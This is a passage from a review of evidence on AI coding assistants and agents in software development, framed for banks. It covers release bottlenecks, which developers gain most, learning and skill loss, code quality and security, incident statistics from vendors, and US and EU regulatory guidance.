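A 180% rise in code therefore raises the next stage's output by 24%, which matches Microsoft's 24% only by coincidence. If the amount of code grew without limit, the first term would shrink to zero and output would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, times its original level. Without more human effort, extra code could raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

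The researchers' best estimate of θ is 0.75, which gives the arriving code more weight than the equal weights in the example. At that value, 2.8 times as much code yields 1.52 times as much output at the next stage, and no amount of code could yield more than 1.59 times. But there are five steps between lines of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each one.

The table shows the result of their formula, with the 0.75 weight, at each step. The calculation starts from the measured rise in lines of code (228% for autocomplete and 741% for agents working beside the developer) and assumes that the tools help only with writing lines.

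| Stage | Autocomplete, formula | Autocomplete, measured | Agents, formula | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The close match for autocomplete isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit those same five measurements. Agents working alongside the developer wrote over three times as many extra lines as autocomplete did, yet the formula predicts almost the same gain in releases, because it gives so much additional code very little effect. The measured gains are much larger than predicted, which suggests that agents also help with later work, such as running tests and preparing pull requests, and that the bottleneck can move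 as tools improve.

The model is very simplified, as Demirer and colleagues say. It uses the same elasticity and weight at every stage, although reviewing a pull request and deciding to publish a release are different jobs. It also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who saves three hours of typing could spend them reviewing. If agents write wordier code, some of the apparent loss between lines and files comes from extra lines that were never useful. But wordier code can't explain why the gains keep shrinking from commits to pull requests and releases.

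### What could this mean for a bank with slow approvals?

The GitHub data cover public projects, and none of these studies measured how long approvals take at a bank, so the rest of this section is inference from their results.

A slow approval process doesn't necessarily limit how much software a bank releases. If every change has to wait ten days but any number can wait at once, a team that submits 24% more changes will release 24% more, ten days later. At Itaú Unibanco, one engineer's output rose more than fivefold while lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days, which is consistent with this kind of delay. Agents can still be worthwhile in these conditions, although customers won't get any single change much sooner.

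Limited approval capacity is a bigger problem. Suppose a bank's approvers can handle 40 changes a week and developers submit 36. If agents raise submissions by 24%, to about 45, the bank can release only 40, a gain of 11%. The rest join a queue that grows by nearly five changes a week. After three months about 60 changes are waiting, which is a week and a half of work for the approvers. New changes then take longer to reach customers than they did before the bank bought the agents.

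Code changes can wait in a queue for review well before formal approval. In public projects, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, the longest wait among the five agents that *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared. At a bank, the same wait would delay a change more if the developer needed several rounds of comments before it could go to the approvers.

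If people are the bottleneck, extra reviewing and testing capacity could be a better investment than more code. In the equal-weights illustration, 2.8 times as much code raised output to 1.24 times its old level. Doubling that code to 5.6 times would raise output only to 1.26, while keeping it at 2.8 times and adding 20% more human effort at the next stage would raise output to 1.47. The exact numbers depend on the assumed weights, but the comparison supports budgeting for reviewers when buying agents. The time an agent saves is also worth more if developers can use some of it to review one another's changes.

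If a bank releases software on a fixed monthly date and merges 24% more changes, each release contains more that could go wrong, and staff have more changes to search through when something does. Releasing more often would avoid this, but only if the bank can approve small changes without repeating the full process for each one.

The bottleneck can also differ between teams in the same bank. In *Releasing Fast and Slow*, Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019) studied the Dutch bank ING, where some of the 611 teams released quickly and others slowly. A bank with a similar mix could give agents to randomly chosen teams of both kinds, then count merged pull requests and the changes that reach production. If merged pull requests rise in both kinds of team but released changes rise only in the fast ones, the slow teams probably need a better release process more than a better agent.

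## Who gains most, and do developers lose skill?

Studies differ on whether AI coding assistants help junior or senior developers more. Early research on autocomplete found larger gains for juniors, a study of GitHub in the journal *Science* found gains only for experienced developers, and Microsoft's data from 2026 show larger gains for the most junior and most senior developers than for those in between. The evidence on learning is more consistent. In several small experiments, people who let AI write their code understood it less well than people who wrote more of it themselves, though those who also asked for explanations mostly did about as well. No published study appears to have followed a company's developers long enough to show whether they get worse at fixing its software.

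### Juniors, seniors or both?

Early evidence suggested that beginners gain more from AI coding assistants. Peng and colleagues thought the differences between participants in their web server trial suggested that the tools could help people move into software careers. Less experienced developers also gained more in the company experiments by Cui and colleagues, and at Ant Group only programmers in their first year clearly gained.

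In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They examined more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers to public Python projects from 2019 to the end of 2024. Since autocomplete leaves no label on the code, they trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code). For human examples, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write new code from the description. Given one human and one AI function it hadn't seen before, the program would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

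By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. When researchers compared each American developer's output across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone, an increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. The rise was 6.2% among experienced developers, while early-career developers had no statistically significant rise. Developers also tried 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries, again almost entirely because of the experienced group.

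Daniotti et al. measure experience by years on GitHub, so someone with 20 years at a bank who recently opened an account counts as a newcomer. They acknowledge that mistakes by the detection program also make the gains look smaller than they are. If the program misjudges beginners' code more often than experienced developers' code, it will understate beginners' gains more.

Microsoft's results for command-line agents fit neither pattern. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. Newer staff and the longest-serving staff also gained more than those who had been at the company for a middling length of time. The researchers are wary of the very large gain for people in their first year. They excluded anyone who had been there less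 than six months, but the other first-year staff may still have been settling in, and new hires merge more as they learn the job, with or without an agent.

Managers usually write less code than engineers, so a large percentage gain at the senior end may mean only a few extra pull requests.

### Why do the results conflict?

Newer tools can't be the whole explanation. The data from Daniotti et al. end in 2024, so they cover much the same kinds of tool as the studies in which juniors gained more. Juniors at Microsoft also gained from agents, which are a newer kind of tool.

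How much each group uses the tool probably explains more. The early studies mostly compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't, and Ant's juniors used theirs about twice as often as its seniors. If output rose by 2% for every tenth of a developer's code that AI writes, then at the rates of use on GitHub, newcomers would gain 7.4% and the most experienced developers 5.4%, even though the tool worked equally well for both. Daniotti et al. avoid this problem by comparing the groups at the same level of use, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues by comparing them at three days of use a week. The two studies still disagree about juniors.

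The two studies also differ in that one counts commits on GitHub and the other counts merged pull requests at Microsoft. A junior developer at Microsoft probably has colleagues who define the tasks and review the code, while a beginner on GitHub may not. Some of the juniors' extra pull requests may therefore have taken up senior colleagues' time, which the count leaves out.

Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. One Microsoft developer likewise doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively. An experiment with 54 computer science students partly supports this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked them to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that gave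 only short, generic snippets. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced games about as accurate as those of students who knew a lot. But the knowledgeable students understood their own code better.

An agent can apparently raise junior developers' output without giving them a senior developer's ability to tell when the code is wrong. That might explain why juniors gained at Microsoft, where experienced colleagues check their work, but not on GitHub, where often nobody does. This is a guess, because neither study measured how much help the juniors got.

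### Learning a new library with and without AI

The most direct test of what professional programmers learn comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want the result it got. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers $150 each to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year and none had used Trio. The researchers gave 26, chosen at random, a chat assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the complete answer on request. The other 26 had the instructions and web search.

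Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that counts the seconds while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 65%. Anthropic's summary gives the second figure as 67%, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points:

4.15 ÷ 27 = 15.4%

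That matches the roughly 65% in Anthropic's own chart. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did, so the 35-minute limit may make the time saved look smaller than it was.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice is probably why the group without AI learned more.

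They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
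| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, so extra effort has to go into understanding the code if it is to help.

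These patterns are promising, but the evidence is weak. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, and the 86% is the average of two people. A bank that told everyone to ask for explanations might not get the same scores. Some assistants now have learning modes meant to encourage this kind of use, but the trial didn't test them.

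Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Only four people had three years or less of coding experience, so the trial can't show whether beginners lose more. The trial also covered only one library and tested people minutes after the task, and their jobs didn't depend on learning the library.

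### Do other studies agree?

The student experiment by Balepur and colleagues found the same problem with an agent. Students who had used the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without it, they did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the chatbot users did better.

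Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let the changes through automatically. But the students who reviewed each file tended to know more beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. If this holds for professionals, developers learn less from reading an agent's code before approving it than from writing the code themselves.

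The longer studies offer less direct evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for two elite international competitions. This could mean strong programmers use AI to learn while others use it to avoid practice. But some people may have turned to AI because they had stopped improving.

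*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews studies of many kinds of learning. In one study, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the large datasets record how people use AI but don't measure what they can do without it.

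Most of this research is about skills that people failed to gain. Much less of it covers whether experts lose skills they already have, though *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists got worse at their work after continuous use of AI.

Juniors may also get fewer chances to practise. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior engineers described using AI to do the small jobs that juniors used to learn from. One asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription". The researchers tentatively suggest that juniors lose these chances most easily at firms with no formal way of training them. Banks with graduate programmes may be better protected if those programmes still include writing and repairing code.

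### Repairing a system during an outage

Suppose a faulty release makes the overnight run charge the instant-transfer fee to every customer under 18, and the bank has until morning to stop it. An agent can help find the fault, but the same incident may have cut off the agent. Even if the agent works, somebody has to decide whether its repair is safe to release.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen.

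| Program | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, so the extra half-minute of searching was small by comparison. The missed faults matter more, because in an outage one missed fault can keep the system down. Participants missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code and 11.5% in their own. Many didn't notice a difference in their understanding, since 18 of the 33 who rated it gave both programs the same score.

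The programs were tiny, and participants searched them soon after writing them. Faults in a bank's software often appear months later, when developers have forgotten much of their own code too. This could narrow the gap, though several participants expected it to widen in larger systems.

The third program may be the most relevant to a bank, because the engineer on duty often didn't write the code that failed. Participants did much worse on code they had never seen than on code they had written with AI. A bank that uses agents to run projects with fewer people, as Itaú did with its signature service, will have fewer engineers who know each system, which could slow repairs more than the use of AI itself.

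Losing the assistant partway through a job may itself cause problems. In randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that people who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once it was gone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) raises the possibility that part of this drop is annoyance at losing a tool, which might wear off. It also cites a study of customer-support staff who kept some of their productivity gains when their AI system went down.

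### Do new skills replace the old ones?

Some researchers think developers are exchanging one set of skills for another. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Participants reported moving from creating code towards checking it, and 82% said they spent less time writing it. Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering" for the new work of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Their survey is good evidence that the job has changed, but it relies on engineers' own accounts and doesn't show that they have become good at supervising.

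Tests taken without AI give the optimistic view better support. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, much as in the Trio trial, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

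However, supervising agents still seems to depend on the older skills. To judge an agent's repair, a developer has to read code and see why it fails, which is what Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested. Balepur's students also tended to understand their code better if they knew more about web programming, even when an agent had written the code. Without such knowledge, a developer can be accountable for code they cannot defend. A junior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said of such code, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works".

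Better agents will probably make some of this knowledge unnecessary, but a bank can't tell from its developers' output which of them still have the part it needs. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people in a logic-puzzle experiment later did worse without AI than their results with it had suggested. A bank could learn more from its outage drills by planting faults in a test copy of a system, switching off the assistant for half the teams at random, and recording how long each team takes to restore service.

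## Does AI assistance make code worse or less secure?

Developers who let AI write their code tend to understand it less well, so it matters more that the code is sound. In the best trial of maintenance, developers who took over AI-assisted code did about as well as those who took over code written without AI. But in open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor, code complexity rose by about 42% and automatic warnings by 30%. A firm that sells measurement software also reported that companies had more bugs and incidents as their use of AI grew, but it had no comparison group. The evidence on security is the weakest. Older tools could write insecure code, but none of the studies below measures how often the agents of late 2026 do.

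### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" covers at least four things, and code can do well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning | In the instant-transfer fee example | Usual measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | an adult pays 2 euros and a 17-year-old pays nothing | tests, or a maintainer's willingness to merge | cases nobody thought to test |
| Secure | a customer can't dodge the fee by sending a false birth date | static analysis, attacks on the running program | weaknesses in the bank's own rules |
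| Easy to change later | a new developer can raise the age limit to 21 in an hour | time a newcomer needs, complexity scores | knowledge that left with the author |
| Stable in operation | the overnight run still finishes after the release | incidents, failed releases, repair time | errors that nobody reports |

If an agent wrote a bank's age limit into six separate files, static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, would probably not flag the duplication. The tests would pass too. The mistake would appear only when the bank changed the limit and a developer updated five of the six files.

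### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The best current models produce a change that a maintainer would merge about half the time. The top score on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark was 45.5% in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the best result in its comparison. The score only approximates a merge rate, because a solution that meets every essential criterion can presumably still lose marks on other criteria.

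Real projects often accept a larger share of agents' pull requests than the benchmark success rate would suggest, as Microsoft's .NET team did. But developers chose those tasks and could fix or abandon a bad attempt before anyone else saw it, whereas benchmark scores include the bad attempts. A bank that hands over tickets without sorting them should expect a success rate closer to the benchmark's.

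The large company trials of Copilot provide little evidence about whether the code was correct. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) points out in its review of earlier work that the only quality measure in the trials by Cui and colleagues was how often the code built successfully, meaning that the system could assemble it into a working program. The success rate fell at Accenture, but the combined trials showed no difference. A successful build is weak evidence of correctness, since code that wrongly charges children a fee would still build. ANZ's coding puzzles were too short to provide much evidence about bugs.

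### Does AI-assisted code slow down the next developer?

Borg and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether AI-assisted code is harder to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and took place in two phases in late 2024. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of those solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to change, the participants who extended AI-assisted solutions should have taken longer.

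The researchers found no significant difference in the trial in completion time or in the quality of the extended code. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains known signs of poor structure, such as conditions nested inside other conditions. Because the programs were small, they made two of the checks stricter than usual so that minor problems would still lower the score. Code from people who habitually used AI may even have led to slightly better scores, but that estimate is very uncertain.

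AI users in the first phase took 30.7% less time at the median, so the first developer may have saved time without slowing down the second. The saving is less certain than the maintenance result because people in the first phase worked in the way they preferred, and only those who already used AI and liked it went into the AI group.

That choice also affects the second phase, because the researchers randomly assigned who inherited which code, but not who used AI to write it. If weaker Java programmers had preferred AI, their code might have been worse for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The researchers adjusted for Java proficiency in part of their analysis, but they relied on participants' own estimates of it.

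Borg and colleagues found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out a modest one. Only about half of the participants were in the second phase, and many of them didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers often relied on people's own estimates of their time. Google's trial had 96 engineers, and the 21% time saving it found still fell just short of statistical significance. Borg and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size in either direction.

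The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score, a way to find bad code. The company would have had more to gain from evidence that AI produces a lot of bad code, so this interest doesn't make the reassuring result suspicious. The bigger limitation is that each program passed to a new developer only once. Only valid solutions went on to the second phase, and nobody had to maintain the code for a year.

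### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor?

Problems too small to notice after one change could add up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The researchers identified adopters by the Cursor configuration files saved with their code. They scanned each project every month with SonarQube, a static analysis program.

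The table gives the average changes after adoption. The intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

| Measure | Change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |

The average gain in lines added was 29%, but it was uneven over time. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, and the gain was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow. A fee rule with five nested conditions would score higher than one that checks the same things in a simple list.

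The comparison adjusts for the number of lines in each project, so larger programs alone shouldn't explain the extra warnings and complexity. Projects in the comparison group may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the figures measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already had. A SonarQube warning may be a false alarm rather than a bug, and the researchers treat the count as an estimate of how much a team would need to check.

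They then tested whether the messier code caused the slowdown. Because code quality and output could each affect the other, they used earlier values of each measure to reduce this problem. They found that projects with more warnings and complexity went on to add fewer lines. They conclude that adopters built up technical debt (work that shortcuts leave for later), which then slowed them down.

This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a team adopts Cursor because it is about to build one large feature, writes a lot of complicated code for two months, and stops when the feature is finished. The researchers checked that adopters and other projects had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes a long build-up unlikely. However, the check can't detect a burst of work that begins in the month the team adopts Cursor.

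The typical project was also very different from a bank's payments system. Half had three contributors or fewer, so there may have been nobody to object when an agent submitted a 600-line function that a bank's reviewers might have sent back. The rise in complexity is good evidence of what can happen when a small team starts using an agent and checks its work no more than before, but the 42% figure isn't a forecast for a large firm.

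### Is AI-written code less secure?

Researchers can measure security by scanning code for known weaknesses, by attacking the finished program, or by giving a model tasks in which an insecure solution is easy to write. Suppose a search box lets bank staff look up a customer by name. If the program puts the typed text directly into a database command, an attacker can type a command instead of a name and read every account. A scan can catch this because the pattern is well known. It is much less likely to catch a fee rule that relies on a birth date sent by the customer's phone, because the code looks ordinary and the only flaw is that the bank shouldn't trust that date.

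Early evidence was worrying but mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* cites several studies that found vulnerabilities in code from OpenAI's early Codex models, Copilot's autocomplete and ChatGPT, as well as controlled experiments with conflicting results on whether people write more or less secure code with a language model's help. Today's agents can run a security scan and fix what it finds, which should help, but they also give the developer more to read.

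The rise in warnings after projects adopted Cursor doesn't show whether their code became less secure, because SonarQube's total combines security warnings with those about reliability and maintainability. If 5 of a project's 100 warnings were about security and the total rose to 130, the project might still have 5 security warnings, or it might have 35.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on vibe coding and documents security failures in applications that people were already using. Running code without reading it is especially bad for security, because normal use can leave a flaw hidden. The search box above works for every member of staff who types a name, so somebody has to read the code or try to attack it to discover the problem.

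Michels and colleagues stopped collecting failures once they had established a pattern, so their review shows that such failures happen but not how often. They also found that models generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults. If that holds for security faults, a bank shouldn't count an agent's approval of its own work as an independent check.

AI can also make software safer. The review cites Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg says that AI used by skilled people has found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had, although he also ended the project's six-year-old programme of rewards for finding security flaws because so many people sent in worthless AI-written bug reports. Attackers can use the same ability. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to 11 launch partners and around 40 other organisations,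 arguing that it could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than most people. A flaw in a bank's code that would once have gone unnoticed for years is therefore more dangerous now, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A single percentage for "insecure AI code" may not apply to a bank's own work. Suppose a model writes insecure code for 40 of 100 tasks that researchers designed as traps. If only one in twenty of a bank's tickets contains such a trap, and the model does equally badly on those, 2% of tickets would end up with a flaw. The rate could also differ between Java and COBOL, or between a model that answers once and an agent that tests its own work. To judge whether AI makes its code less secure, the bank would also need the same figure for its own developers, who fall into some of these traps too.

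### More bugs, slower reviews

The largest set of operational figures comes from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. It covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, with data from the teams' systems for tracking tasks, storing code and recording incidents. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest.

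Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), updated in September, contains newer figures from the latest 12 months of data, again from 22,000 developers.

| Measure | Analysis of March 2026 | Newer analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% | not given |
| Bugs per developer | +54% | not given |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
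| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Average time in testing | +33.7% | +300.6% |

AI use grew at most firms, so these are probably mostly comparisons of earlier and later quarters, with no control group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. Layoffs, a new product or better recording of incidents could explain part of the result.

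The bug figures from March are at least consistent with one another. If bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%, each developer must have merged about 20% more pull requests (1.54 ÷ 1.287 = 1.20). Faros reports a similar rise of 16.2%.

The incident figures don't fit together nearly as well. If incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half:

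1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46

That is hard to reconcile with developers merging more. The two figures probably describe different sets of teams, because Faros reports a measure if at least six companies have data for it. A few teams that rarely had incidents could also distort the average, because a team that goes from 1 incident to 7 counts as a 600% rise. The claim that incidents per pull request more than tripled is therefore the weakest in the report, though it is also one of the most striking.

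The newer figures make more sense. Monthly incidents rose 125.4% and incidents per pull request rose 14.5%, which implies that teams merged nearly twice as many pull requests and that most of the extra incidents came from the extra volume. Faros takes the smaller rise per pull request as a sign that the quality of individual changes has largely stabilised. But the newer analysis covers only the latest 12 months, when many teams were already using AI heavily, so their incident rate may have been high before it rose another 14.5%.

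The rise in review time means a typical task spent more than five times as long in review. Faros thinks reviewers are working harder on code that wasn't ready. Some surely are, but the figure comes from task-tracking systems, which record how long a task has the status "in review". If a reviewer opens a change after two days and reads it for 20 minutes, the system records two days. The wait before the first review also rose, by 156.6%, so at least part of the problem is that reviewers have too much to review.

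Faros concludes that firms should improve the code before it reaches reviewers, and that adding reviewers only treats a symptom. It has a commercial interest in this advice, because it sells products for guiding agents as they write code. Better code at the start would help, but the number of changes merged without any review rose by 76%, so a shortage of reviewing also looks like part of the cause.

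Faros cites a 2026 survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. In the survey, 94% rated AI-generated code above human code at the point of review, but 78% said their organisation had seen production incidents increase. Both answers could be accurate if AI writes tidy, well-named code whose faults appear only under real traffic. Alternatively, the leaders may have rated the code without reading much of it.

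### Do good engineering practices protect a firm?

Faros disagrees on this question with DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery (unrelated to the EU law of the same abbreviation). DORA's latest annual survey ran from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and had 5,000 respondents, according to TechTarget. In the 2024 survey, respondents who used more AI reported slower delivery. In 2025, AI use was no longer linked to slower delivery, but it was still linked to unstable releases.

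Google DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up the result as higher throughput, often at the expense of stability "if your foundation isn't solid". This suggests that a bank with thorough tests and dependable release systems could gain throughput with less risk to stability.

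Faros found no such protection for firms with strong engineering practices before AI, whose bugs and incidents rose as much as everyone else's. Faros argues that surveys record how productive developers feel and miss what happens later, and its own data have the advantage of coming directly from firms' systems. But DORA's survey respondents also reported instability, so the survey didn't miss the problem entirely. The two may also define a strong organisation differently, and a firm with few incidents needs only a few more for a large percentage rise. Neither source shows what would have happened to the same firms without AI, so it is still unclear whether strong practices protect them.

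The size of the effect on stability is also unclear. In 2026, DORA published a calculator for the return on AI tools, which InfoQ (2026) describes. In its example, the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem in production, rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. The example is a useful reminder to budget for failures, but the rise is assumed rather than measured, and firms can replace it with their own figures.

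The effect probably varies a lot between firms. According to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, many organisations' change failure rates now move by three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. The rate might rise to 7% at one firm and fall to 1% at another, and the two changes would cancel out in an average. DX, which sells measurement tools, found that code had become easier to maintain but developers had become less confident about changing it. Financial services firms were among the slowest to deliver but reported the highest perceived quality. Their checks may be catching more problems, or people who work slowly may feel better about the result.

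### Why can the trial and the incident data both be right?

AI assistance can increase the total number of bugs an operations team has to handle, even if each change is as good as before. A trial like the one by Borg and colleagues doesn't measure this total, because it compares one piece of code with another. Suppose a bank merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause a bug, which makes 20 bugs. If agents raise the number of changes by 24%, as at Microsoft, and the bug rate stays at 2%, the bank will have about 25 bugs a month and its on-call staff will be busier.

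More changes also leave reviewers less time for each one. If the bank's reviewers have 500 hours a month, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 changes, but only 24 minutes on each of 1,240. Suppose the share of changes with a bug rises from 2% to 2.5% as a result. The number of buggy changes then rises from 20 to 31 a month, or 55%, even though the agent's code was no worse than a person's when it reached review. Larger pull requests make this more likely, because reviewers have more lines to read in the same time.

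The trial also left out much of what goes wrong in production, because its participants extended a small application with a clear task and no customers. A change to a bank's fee code can pass every test and still fail at the end of the month because an overnight program expected the old format. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI's productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature systems, though they note that no study in their review set out to test this. Code quality may follow a similar pattern, in which case results from a small application would be too optimistic for most banks.

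Borg and colleagues studied assistants from 2024, while Faros' figures include Claude Code and other agents from 2025 and 2026. Newer models write better code, but developers give them bigger tasks and read less of the code they get back. It is hard to tell which of these changes has had more effect, because no trial has repeated the handover with code written by a current agent.

The most likely explanation is that each AI-assisted change is not much worse, but firms are merging more of them, in larger pieces and with less checking. The Cursor study is the main evidence against the first point, but its small projects are a poor match for a bank's. If this explanation is right, a bank could have more incidents even as its agents improve. A bank that merges twice as many changes has to halve the share that fail to keep the number of incidents the same.

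## What do financial regulators require?

Few financial rules mention AI coding assistants, but rules on software changes, suppliers, data and records apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. EU law requires banks to test source code before it goes live and to have each change approved by someone independent of the people who requested it and carried it out. In the United States, the banking agencies' guidance on models has excluded generative AI since April 2026. The main new US text on generative AI is a framework for examiners, which places no obligations on banks. A letter from Australia's supervisor discusses AI-generated code directly but adds no formal requirements.

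A supervisor can penalise a bank for breaking a law or a binding rule. Guidance describes what supervisors consider good practice, and a bank may use a different approach if it controls the risk. Banks still tend to follow guidance closely, because the supervisors who wrote it also examine them.

### Is an assistant a "model"?

Supervisors expect banks to inventory, validate and monitor the models they rely on, such as one that estimates how many borrowers will default. This is called model risk management. From 2011, the main US guidance on it was SR 11-7, which called for people independent of a model's developers to check the model. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

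It was debatable whether an AI coding assistant fitted that definition. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a quantitative estimate, but the developer receives code. A bank that treated the assistant as a model might have had to validate each new version before developers could use it, which could have delayed the gains that model upgrades seem to bring.

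For now, AI coding assistants do not count as models under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other banking agencies on April 17. The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Code that an assistant writes may still be part of a model.

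| Item | Model under the 2026 guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistant | no | generative AI is out of scope |
| Check that refuses transfers above 10,000 euros | no | a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| Spreadsheet that adds up a day's transfers | no | simple arithmetic |
| Complex statistical score that estimates the risk of fraud | yes | turns data into a quantitative estimate |

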